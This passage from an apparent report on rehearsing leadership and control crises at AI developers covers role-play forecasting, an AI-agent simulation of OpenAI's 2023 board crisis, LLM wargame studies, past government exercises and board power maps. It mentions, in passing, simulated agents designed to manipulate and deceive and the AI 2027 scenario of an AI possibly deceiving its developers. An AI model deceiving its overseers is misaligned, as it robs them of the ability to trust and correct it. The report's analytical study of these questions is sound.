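Even that success is hard to score. Armstrong writes that his players chose among three outcomes, but Green lists four, including strikes of three different lengths, and counts only a long strike as correct. It is unclear whether Armstrong's six runs predicted a long strike or just a strike. If the latter, the game theorists did better, because 88 percent of them expected a strike of some length.

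The game theorists' forecasts may also have been a poor test of game theory. Green wrote to 558 people and received forecasts from 21. They spent about 40 minutes on each case, and there is no evidence that they built formal models. Spending longer did not make them more accurate. His results are a fair guide to what a company would get by emailing a game theorist for an opinion, but they do not show that a careful mathematical model would fail.

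Green and Armstrong were also close. Armstrong supplied several of the conflicts and about a third of the 105 role-play forecasts. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong disclosed that he had promised Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the first paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He also praised the paper and called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, and nobody outside their circle seems to have repeated the full comparison since. The 1991 study reproduced how the Panalba boards behaved, but it did not compare forecasting methods.

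Role-play also seems to work best with two opposed parties. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom an American political party will nominate for president. These conventions have to represent many states and interest groups. Over the period when both existed, the conventions and opinion polls each got eight of 12 nominations right. OpenAI's crisis involved a divided board, a dismissed chief executive, an interim one, the staff, Microsoft and briefly Anthropic, so it was more like a convention than a two-sided pay dispute.

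Still, the difference between 62 and 31 percent is large, and both researchers have been open about their methods. Running ten role-plays is probably a better way to forecast a dispute between two clear sides than asking a group of confident advisers. Nobody has good evidence on whether the same is true of a dispute among six parties.

### Fable Studio's simulation of the OpenAI crisis

Fable Studio, an AI entertainment and games company, tried the six-party version with AI models instead of students. *Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 simulations of the five days at OpenAI. The players were AI agents, language models given a character and the ability to take actions. Each played a real person, such as Altman, Murati, Sutskever or Nadella, and had the goal of controlling OpenAI or ending the week in the best possible position.

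Every run began with the announcement of Altman's dismissal. The agents took four turns a day, one of them for sleep, according to GamesBeat's *Will Sam Altman always win the OpenAI board fight*. On its turn, an agent received a summary of the situation, listed possible moves, compared them with its goal and earlier decisions, and chose one, such as phoning another agent or forming an alliance. Between rounds, the organisers could introduce news to everyone or to a single agent. Another AI model acted as umpire, reading the record of each round to name a winner and naming an overall winner at the end.

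Altman returned in four of the 20 runs. The researchers concluded that this showed "how unlikely that outcome ultimately was", and Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, told GamesBeat much the same.

The result does not support that conclusion. Even as an estimate of what the simulator would do if Fable kept running it, 20 runs is a small number. A standard way to calculate a 95 percent interval for a proportion, the Wilson method, uses the formula

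[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share (0.2), n is the number of runs (20) and z is 1.96. The answer is 0.248 ± 0.168, or roughly 8 to 42 percent. The simulated Altman might return in one run in twelve over the long term, or in two out of five.

More runs would narrow the interval, to about 18 to 22 percent if Altman returned in 400 of 2,000. But every run would still use the same models, character descriptions, goals and umpire, so an error in any of them would affect all 2,000 runs. The interval describes how often this simulator brings Altman back, and the real probability could lie far outside it. Human role-play has the same weakness, but Green could compare his players' decisions with what happened in eight real conflicts, while Fable had only one.

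GamesBeat also reported that four was the most wins for any agent. The simulation therefore picked the right person by Green's method of taking the most common result. Counting this as a success would be generous, because the lead rests on only four runs out of 20. But the result fits badly with Fable's claim that the simulation showed his return to be unlikely.

It is also unclear what counted as winning. In the fifteenth run, the umpire declared Dario Amodei of Anthropic the overall winner because he had recruited OpenAI's people, explaining that "true power lies not in the title". That may be shrewd, but a board could not use it to predict who would be chief executive. The umpire's rulings were also full of jokes, and the one that gave Altman the first round of the last simulation began with "the sweet smell of irony and desperation". A human umpire would probably be asked to explain such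 a ruling again.

More seriously, no player seems to have represented the staff. Johnson and colleagues name only prominent individuals as agents, and employees appear mainly as talent for them to recruit. Without an agent able to organise the staff's threat to leave, the simulation left out one of Altman's main sources of power, so it probably underestimated his chances.

What the models had learned about the real people and events may also have affected the results. Green changed the names and excluded anyone who identified a case. Fable used the real names, and GamesBeat noted with interest that the model had information about these famous people and could predict how they would behave. Johnson and colleagues do not describe checking whether the models had learned how the real crisis ended. Altman usually lost in the simulations, so the agents were evidently not just repeating the real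 outcome. But what a model has learned about Altman or Toner could still affect how it plays them, and journalists wrote much of their coverage of both after the crisis.

Fable's aims affected the results too. Saatchi said that AI characters were usually "nice but dull" and that he wanted aggressive ones who could manipulate and deceive. That is reasonable for a television company, but it gives the simulated directors less reason to compromise than real directors may have had. Johnson and colleagues mention other limits, including that the models invented facts in long runs and had a poor grasp of time. They also date the crisis to November 2024 in one passage and September 2023 in another.

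### How language models differ from human players

Later researchers compared language models with people more carefully, mostly in simulated international crises. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that American students had used in four exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This was little better than chance, since each list had three to six options and choosing at random would produce agreement of about 17 to 33 percent.

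This is a bad sign for simulating a control crisis, where the later moves matter most. Agreement was highest in a wildfire exercise, where the parties mostly had to cooperate, and lowest in a dispute over the Arctic. The models chose harsher actions in the second round, but they justified them in terms of stability and coordination and reasoned little about how to defeat an opponent. A model playing an angry investor might similarly sue the board and describe the lawsuit as a contribution to good governance.

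An earlier comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), had similar results. Models and human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions in a wargame between the United States and China. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply asked for the team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to each other, which is particularly worrying because interaction seems to be what makes human role-play accurate. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) also reports that AI agents differed from people in how they resolved conflicts.

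Models may be especially bad at backing down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had leading models play opposing heads of state in nuclear crises. Some became less aggressive under pressure, but none made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The OpenAI crisis ended because the directors conceded and Sutskever changed sides. A simulation whose players never give in could not have reproduced that ending. The same models might be more willing to concede in a board dispute, where jobs are at stake rather than nuclear war, but an organiser should check this before relying on them.

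Small changes to the rules also have large effects. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games in which they could go to war. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5 percent when the players could communicate and rose to 100 percent when they knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. When Payne gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a deadline, its median peak on his escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Fable's agents were competing for the best position at the end of five days, whereas the real participants did not know how long the crisis would last. If the agents knew when the game would stop, that alone may have made them more ruthless.

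*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. In these studies, some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Character descriptions can decide the result. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had AI agents lead two invented countries that both wanted the same province. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, one run in 20 led to armed conflict. The figure was four in 20 when one leader would accept war, and 14 in 20 when both would. Lamparth and colleagues had found that models could not account for players' backgrounds, so the effect of the instructions is encouraging. But it also means that a single sentence about how badly the chief executive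 wants the job back may determine the forecast. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much faith in the raw probabilities.

The case for using AI agents to explore possibilities is stronger than the case for using them to predict outcomes. One system completed a tabletop exercise in under a minute that would take a small group of people 20 minutes or more. An organiser could run hundreds of versions overnight, look for moves that nobody on the planning team had considered, and give the most interesting ones to human players. In one of Fable's runs, Murati kept the top job while the other agents undermined each other. It would be useful for a board to consider that possibility, even though nobody knows how likely it was.

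Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies. These newer models may imitate people better, though greater size does not guarantee it. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), where AI agents managed a simulated company's money, a small model did far better than a much larger one from the same family. Both human professionals did much better than the AI agents as a group.

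A more direct test would be to have AI agents act out disguised conflicts and compare their decisions with the real ones, as Green did with students. The studies described here mostly compare models with other players or with theories of strategy, so they cannot show whether AI role-play predicts the outcomes of real conflicts. Green's eight conflicts would be a poor choice because he put the descriptions online and published the outcomes, so both may be in the models' training data.

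## What past crisis exercises foresaw and missed

Governments have sometimes rehearsed a crisis shortly before a similar one happened, and investigators or journalists have compared the two. These exercises dealt with banks, storms, pandemics and elections rather than company boards. They are still useful to anyone rehearsing a control crisis, because participants often discovered that nobody was sure who had the power to act.

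### Northern Rock

In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which shared responsibility for the stability of Britain's banks, simulated a crisis in the mortgage market. In their scenario, foreign banks suddenly withdrew money that some British lenders relied on. Cohen and Giles (2009), in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004*, reported that the exercise centred on Northern Rock, which was growing fast, and HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender.

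Three years later, banks did stop lending to each other. On September 14, 2007, Northern Rock announced that the Bank of England was giving it an emergency loan. Savers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion within days, until the Treasury promised to guarantee their deposits. HBOS later needed a rescue too. The exercise closely matched these events, though spokespeople for the Bank and the Financial Services Authority said its aim had been to uncover weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail.

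The organisers had tested how to handle a bank that was short of cash, but not one that was insolvent, or unable to pay its debts even with more time. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the organisers' own report noted that the authorities had hardly thought about how to deal with a large insolvent bank or who would do it. In 2005 the authorities concluded that the law allowed them only to let such a bank collapse or bail it out. The Treasury did not make this a priority while the economy was doing well. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities began work on new rules. They published a discussion paper in October 2007, the month after the run on Northern Rock.

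The government had no power to take over Northern Rock, and ordinary insolvency proceedings would have locked savers out of their accounts for months. The Treasury supported a search for a buyer until February 2008, then nationalised the bank under a law enacted the day before. When Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, got into trouble that September, the same law let the Treasury act quickly.

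Northern Rock was surviving on public support while it looked for a buyer, but the Treasury regarded the bank's directors as in charge of the search, according to the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). A scenario about a temporary cash shortage gave nobody a reason to ask who should run a bank that depended on public support.

The authorities also ignored some of what they learned. Cohen and Giles' sources said the regulators saw in 2004 how vulnerable the two banks were but decided they could not force them to change, partly because banks with this strategy were profitable and growing. A safety team that wants to withdraw a popular AI model may also be told that the model is profitable and growing. Minutes of the Bank's oversight committee from September 12, 2007, two days before the emergency loan became public, recorded the Bank executives' view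 that recent events had "proven the sense and strength of the tripartite framework", HuffPost UK reported. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's spending watchdog, later said the Treasury's lack of preparation had been evident since 2004 but "nothing much was done", according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 more than 300 officials and volunteers spent a week planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that moved slowly over New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise but left only about six weeks to prepare it, so the organisers used it to write a plan instead of testing one, as is usual. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's later investigation, lists the scenario's predictions: citywide flooding, overwhelmed emergency services, hospital generators running out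 of fuel and 67,000 deaths.

Most of these predictions came true when Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, but the storm killed fewer than 2,000 people. Several of the city's levees also gave way. The planners had expected water to flow over the levees, but *Hurricane Pam Exercise* notes that they did not expect the levees to fail.

Senator Susan Collins, who led the investigation, said the states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees. After FEMA cut the funding, they chose a milder storm and dropped the evacuation, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). FEMA's witnesses told the Senate that other studies had already covered evacuation before a storm, so the money was better spent on the aftermath. This was a reasonable choice on a small budget, but it left the levees and the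 evacuation untested.

The failure to arrange buses is harder to excuse. FEMA had known since at least 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. It postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. At a follow-up session in July 2005, participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. They also recorded that transport planning was less than 10 percent complete, and a city official told them that New Orleans did not have enough qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina hit New Orleans.

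The unfinished plan still helped. Rescuers took people to nearby high ground, as it suggested, and doctors treated some of them at medical centres that the planners had discussed only days earlier. FEMA's staff made copies of the plan as the storm approached. One overnight team read it and found federal tasks that nobody had started.

### Crimson Contagion

From August 13 to 16, 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic of a new bird flu with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The country could not make enough masks or other protective equipment, and in a real pandemic it could not import enough either. States did not know how to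 request supplies. HHS and FEMA sent the White House separate briefings, and people were unsure which were official.

The report is dated January 2020, the month in which the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Shortages of masks and confusion over who was in charge soon followed. HuffPost, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. In five months, officials could have settled how HHS was to direct other departments, or who briefed the White House. They could not have built a mask industry in that time, so it would be unfair to blame them for every shortage.

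One of the report's legal assumptions was wrong. HHS thought FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency under that law, and he later approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states. In a board exercise, the company's lawyer might similarly tell the players that a contract or charter forbids something. The organisers should let the players challenge this, because a real investor with enough at stake would challenge it.

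The organisers had also chosen a disease for which the government already had some vaccine. For Covid-19 it had none.

### Two games about the 2020 election

The 2020 US presidential election led to something very like a control crisis, because the losing candidate still commanded the government and would not accept that he had to leave. Two groups with opposing politics had simulated such a dispute beforehand.

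The founders of the Transition Integrity Project feared that Donald Trump would disrupt the 2020 election or the handover. In June that year the project ran four matrix games, each starting from a different election result. According to its report, *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020), 67 people played, including former governors and campaign staff. Each game had seven teams of two or three, representing the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. Teams could try anything they liked, and the umpires used dice to add chance to their rulings.

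In all four games, the players representing Trump immediately cast doubt on the results. A campaign's first move was often decisive because everyone else then had to respond to its version of events. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem after reports that Altman was calling his dismissal a coup. The project correctly warned that Trump would probably contest the result by legal and extra-legal means, that he might press state officials to defy the vote, and that federal law gave Congress little guidance for settling a dispute on January 6, 2021.

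The players predicted other people's behavior less accurately. In several games, the Trump team persuaded Republican state legislatures to send Congress rival lists of electors, the people who formally choose the president. No legislature did so in reality, although Trump's supporters in seven states signed unofficial lists. The project had warned that this move might be unrealistic because too few players represented the states. It had also put all elected Republicans in one team of two or three players, who had to agree on each move and usually supported Trump. This made a split among Republicans unlikely in the games. In the real dispute, several Republicans, notably Georgia's secretary of state and Vice President Mike Pence, stopped Trump by refusing to cooperate.

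The project deliberately left out legal strategy, but Trump and his allies later lost about 60 lawsuits. *Trump allies at Heritage declare 2024 election illegitimate in advance* notes that the project worried about violence but did not imagine a deadly riot at the Capitol.

The Claremont Institute and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, both conservative organisations, ran the second game. In their *79 Days to Inauguration Taskforce Report* (2020), they complained that everyone in the first project opposed Trump and therefore assumed that his side would routinely break the law. Their 35 players spent six days on a single scenario, an election with no clear winner. Some played courts, including the Supreme Court, and others played social media companies. The organisers correctly concluded that the legal system would cope. They also had Russia send unmarked troops into Estonia and Latvia, which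 did not happen.

The Bulwark's *Notes on an Authoritarian Conspiracy* describes a game in which left-wing radicals were rioting in Washington on January 6. The participants considered left-wing street violence almost certain. They had the right day and city, but the people who stormed the Capitol were Trump's supporters.

The Transition Integrity Project came closer to what happened, but each group expected the worst from its opponents. Directors planning to dismiss a chief executive are also likely to play her as greedier and more ruthless than she is. Someone who likes her would probably play her better. A game's rules can also exaggerate hostility. The players representing Trump consistently rejected offers to negotiate his departure, and the project said it could not tell whether he would do the same or whether the game had rewarded partisan behaviour.

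### When the organisers reject a result

Organisers sometimes reject a result during the game. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a wargame costing about $250 million in which American forces fought an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans could not intercept them, then launched a surprise missile attack that sank 16 American warships.

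The organisers restored the ships and carried on because thousands of troops had come to train and would otherwise have had little left to do. They later restricted what Van Riper's side could do, and he gave up his command in protest. Restarting may well have been right for training, but the later rounds were a poor test of the American plan because the enemy could no longer use its best moves.

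This could easily happen in a board exercise if the player representing the dismissed chief executive wins in the first half hour. The organisers can restart the game to give everyone practice, as long as they record the first result and report it to the board.

### Exercises that people forget

These cases make exercises look better at predicting events than they probably are, because people remember the ones that matched later events. In the years after 2004, the British authorities also simulated a cyberattack on the financial system and a flu pandemic, and those exercises are much less famous. Nobody has a complete list of exercises, so nobody can say how often they match what happens.

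The 2024 election offers some counterexamples. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sponsored a second Transition Integrity Project, in which 50 experts played for ten days (The Federalist, *In 2020 the left predicted Trump would cling to office*, 2024). Its report suggested that President Biden might try to keep the White House "by force" if he lost, the Associated Press reported on July 11 (*The GOP group behind Project 2025 floats conspiracy theory that Biden will*, 2024). Biden withdrew from the race ten days later. In October the organisers of two University of Pennsylvania exercises judged that election unrest was realistic and perhaps likely (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, *Democracy on the Front Lines*, 2024). Trump won, and Congress certified the result without a challenge (WHYY, *Trump is certified as the 2024 election winner without challenge*).

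The warnings may still have been reasonable. Biden left the race before the election, and the unrest might have happened after a closer result. But if Trump's opponents had rioted that winter, the Pennsylvania exercises would probably be as well known as the Hurricane Pam exercise.

A vague scenario is also easy to match with events afterwards. In 2005 Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, described the 2004 exercise as one in which trouble at an institution that "isn't terribly big" spread to a very big one. That description would have fitted many possible banking crises. The exercise is impressive because of which two banks it involved, but the public learned their names only in 2009.

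Organisers' summaries can mislead too. One organiser said in July 2020 that "all of our scenarios ended in both street-level violence and political impasse", according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *A bipartisan group secretly gathered to game out a contested Trump-Biden election* (2020). The project's full report, published a week later, describes one game in which Trump eventually accepted defeat. Anyone judging an organiser's record should ask for the original reports, including those of exercises whose scenarios matched no later event.

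### Hard questions and unused findings

Several organisers left out a subject that later proved important. The British authorities did not test insolvency, Hurricane Pam did not include an evacuation before the storm, and the first election project did not cover the courts. The organisers had reasons, but people often leave out a subject because it is difficult or someone else's job, and it may go wrong in a real crisis for the same reasons. A developer rehearsing a dismissal might leave out its contract with its largest investor because only the finance team understands it. OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests that the investor should be one of the first parties to include.

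Useful findings also went unused when nobody was required to act on them. Officials at every level knew that New Orleans needed buses, but each could assume that another would provide them. The British authorities had recorded the question of who would deal with an insolvent bank but left it unresolved for years. The National Audit Office recommended that, after future exercises, the authorities agree on an action plan with target dates and check their progress.

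Before September 2007, the British authorities had found the same gap in the law through at least three exercises but had not closed it. The BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reports that a parliamentary committee later criticised them for playing too few financial wargames, but running more would not necessarily have helped.

### Games about the future of AI

Researchers also use games to explore how advanced AI might develop. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, lasting almost 200 hours in total. AI companies arranged four for their own people, and universities, think tanks and other groups arranged most of the rest.

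Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams represent states, normally the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Google or Baidu. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out what happens. Teams can develop technologies from a fixed set, and each team has scores for its money and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

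The facilitators noticed that companies usually ended up racing each other. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players constantly stole AI models and research secrets. They found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when a government stepped in, for instance by nationalising a company or partnering with it. When one side was about to win the race, the other sometimes used military force to stop it. The facilitators say the games made them more worried about a war over AI.

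These observations are weak evidence about the real world. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to, so some may have expected a dangerous race before playing. The game also covers events years ahead, so most of its storylines have no real outcome to compare them with.

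The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future published in April 2025. The story's outcome depends on a committee's vote on whether to stop using an AI system that may be deceiving its developers, a decision close to a safety shutdown. But the group wrote that vote into the story, so it is not evidence of how real directors would behave.

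Intelligence Rising also treats each developer as a single team, much as the first election project treated elected Republicans, which is a more basic limitation for anyone interested in control crises. The players on a team can disagree about a move, but none of them represents a board that could dismiss the chief executive, an investor who could object or staff who could leave. American elections can bring in a new president during the game, and the facilitators found them disruptive, but none of the 12 recurring storylines they list involves a company changing its leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman more than three years into this series of games, and a player running OpenAI as one team would have had no reason to expect it.

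## Working out who can decide and who can block

The organiser of an exercise draws up a power map to find out which parties inside and outside the company need their own players. The map lists every party that can make, block or undo a decision, along with the legal or practical source of that power.

The map should start from one specific decision, such as dismissing the chief executive this week, because "Who controls the company?" is too vague to answer. At Tarn AI, the invented company whose board voted three to two for a dismissal, the three directors in the majority can make that decision. The finance chief can obstruct it by refusing to become interim chief executive, and the shareholders may be able to undo it by replacing the directors. If Tarn's cloud contract lets its supplier demand payment in advance when the chief executive leaves, the supplier also belongs on the map, even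 if it doesn't want to take sides.

For each party, the organiser should also write down how fast it can act and what it would lose by acting. A lawsuit that takes a year to win will not settle a five-day crisis, though the threat of one might frighten a director on the first day.

### What the documents settle

Formal powers come from state law, the charter, the bylaws (the rules for running the board) and private agreements among shareholders. The most important is the power to appoint and remove directors, because whoever can replace the board can undo most of what it does.

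Under Delaware's default rules, a board meeting needs a majority of the directors present, called a quorum, and a majority of those present can then decide. On a seven-member board, four directors are a quorum, and three of those four can carry a vote. A company's own rules can set higher thresholds.

Delaware also has different rules for directors and shareholders who want to act without a meeting. Directors must all consent in writing, while shareholders need only as many signatures as they would need votes, unless the charter forbids them to act this way. A founder with most of the votes may therefore be able to replace a whole board in a single day, while a board with one dissenter has to call a meeting before it can act.

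The bylaws usually set how much notice directors must receive of a special meeting, and a court may overturn a decision if the majority kept some directors uninformed. Two days' notice, for example, gives a chief executive two days to call investors. The organiser should build the real notice period into the exercise because it determines how long a plan can stay secret.

Share classes and vetoes need the closest reading. A company can issue shares with many votes, no votes or the right to elect particular directors, and investors often negotiate a veto over specific decisions. Some of these terms are private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier Anthropic charter under which certain matters needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors (five people on a seven-member board) or one particular director elected by investors.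 The list of matters was in a secret agreement, so an outsider could have read the whole charter without learning which decisions the rule covered.

### Counting the votes at OpenAI

Suppose that dismissing Sam Altman took four of the six votes on OpenAI's board and that every director voted. One director's vote changes the result only if exactly three of the other five vote yes. Those five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and exactly three of them vote yes in

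5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

of those ways. Each director is therefore decisive in 10 of 32 combinations, or 31 percent. This share is called the Banzhaf index, after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise the voting rules of a county government.

By this measure the six directors were equally powerful, but Altman and Greg Brockman were very unlikely to vote for Altman's dismissal. With both opposed, the other four all had to agree, so each of them had a veto. Yet the index for each of the four falls from 31 percent to 12.5 percent, because a director is now decisive only when the other three all vote yes.

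The sociologist James Coleman addressed this problem in 1971 by measuring the power to block separately from the power to pass a motion. Six directors can vote in 64 ways, of which 22 have at least the four yes votes needed to pass a motion. Each director's yes is essential in 10 of those 22, so the power to block is 10/22, or 45 percent. In 10 of the 42 failed votes, a given director could pass the motion by switching from no to yes, so the power to pass is 10/42, or 24 percent. Once two directors are certain to oppose, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and only one succeeds. Each of the four then has a blocking power of 100 percent and a passing power of 1/15, or about 7 percent. Any of the four directors could therefore have stopped the dismissal, but none could do much alone to bring it about.

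The dismissal removed Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving four directors, so a majority was now three. When Ilya Sutskever changed sides on Monday, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner still had enough votes to refuse to bring Altman back. Reinstating him also took three votes, so Sutskever needed at least two of them to agree, and the voting rules did not require them to.

This count assumes the default rules, and OpenAI's may have been different. Its founding certificate, dated December 2015 and filed with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017), created OpenAI as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Delaware law allows such a corporation to use its certificate to replace many of the default rules.

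The rules on written decisions and quorum especially deserve checking. Under the default rule for acting without a meeting, all six directors would have had to sign the document that dismissed Altman, so four signatures were enough only if the directors also held a valid meeting or OpenAI had its own rule. For a quorum, lawyers generally count empty seats when they work out a majority of a Delaware board. If OpenAI's bylaws fixed the board at six and kept that rule, any meeting after the dismissal needed all four remaining directors, and Sutskever could have blocked it by not attending. If the bylaws counted only directors in office, the other three could have acted without him.

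The main accounts of that week do not mention Sutskever trying this, and a paralysed board could not have rehired Altman anyway. But someone replaying the crisis should find the bylaws in force in November 2023, which may differ from the 2017 version, because a player with a good lawyer will look for this kind of tactic.

More seriously, a voting-power index assigns no power to Satya Nadella, Mira Murati or the staff, because none of them had a vote. It also treats each director's vote as an independent coin toss, although Sutskever's memo helped to persuade the others. And it doesn't cover the period after the vote, when the directors' main difficulties began.

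### Powers outside the boardroom

Employees have power when enough of them can leave together and have somewhere to go, as at OpenAI in 2023. Staff at Google have since protested with much less leverage. After Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks in April 2026, more than 580 employees signed an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reconsider, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). They were a tiny fraction of Google's workforce, and no rival had offered to hire them all. Staff in London began a union drive in May, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

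Individual researchers can do more damage by leaving than such numbers suggest. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. An organiser should ask which ten departures would hurt most, as well as how many people might sign a letter.

Suppliers of computing power can matter as much as staff because a frontier AI developer cannot train or run its models without them. The contract should state when a supplier may cut off service or demand payment. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's stock-market filing. A developer that stopped selling a model would still owe rent on the machines.

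Investors who promised money in stages can hold back the next payment. This threat has been weaker at Anthropic since the company sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30. Anthropic could probably get through a year in which a few investors withheld money, but a smaller developer that needs new money every few months could not.

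The same company can appear on a map several times. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, owns 13.4 percent of its stock and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Google's shares carry no vote on general matters, but its contracts give it other rights. Zinner points out that having such rights is not evidence of using them to apply pressure. In an exercise, one person could play Google and decide which of its interests comes first, as the real company would have to.

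Large customers can cancel their contracts, and a government can also discourage others from buying. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A federal court ruled on August 27, 2026, that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By then the designation had been in place for months. In a week-long crisis, players should treat such an order as in force even if they expect a court to overturn it.

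### Who controls the developers in late 2026

The table shows where the main powers lie at five developers. The last column is a judgement about practical pressure.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors? | Who can dismiss the person in charge? | Who could undo that? | Who could obstruct it without a board vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | The Foundation, by changing the board | Staff, Microsoft and other suppliers |
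| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; the founders' share normally decides the other three | The board | The trust, by replacing its directors, within limits | Staff, founders, Amazon, Google and other suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect the parent company's board; two founders hold about half the votes | Google's chief executive | Alphabet's board | Researchers whom rivals want to hire |
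| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, in law | Zuckerberg, by replacing the board | Senior researchers, lenders |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | The board, in law | Musk, by replacing the board | Senior engineers, lenders, government customers |

### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees it. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

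The Foundation can also remove directors, but the word "sole" does not cover this power, so another party may have it too. If the other shareholders could remove a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement, so they could disrupt the board but not take it over.

If the company's board dismissed Altman today, the Foundation would have the formal power to dismiss that board, but the two boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. An exercise that gives each board its own team would probably exaggerate how independently they act. It would be more realistic to have the same players sit on both boards and to make them say which one they are speaking for.

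Microsoft came out of OpenAI's restructuring with about 27 percent of the company, slightly more than the Foundation. But its shares do not let it appoint directors, and the company's charter adopts the nonprofit's charitable mission as its public benefit, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original plan. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only that mission. So an investor trying to stop a safety shutdown would have a weaker legal argument at OpenAI than at most public benefit corporations.

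OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted papers for a stock-market listing. If it publishes them, an organiser should check the removal rule there first.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

Anthropic divides power among more parties. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Public investors buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N, which has no general vote. OpenAI also has a Class N, but that one carries control of the board.

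The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors for one-year terms. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so trustees who disliked a decision would have to work through the directors the trust elects.

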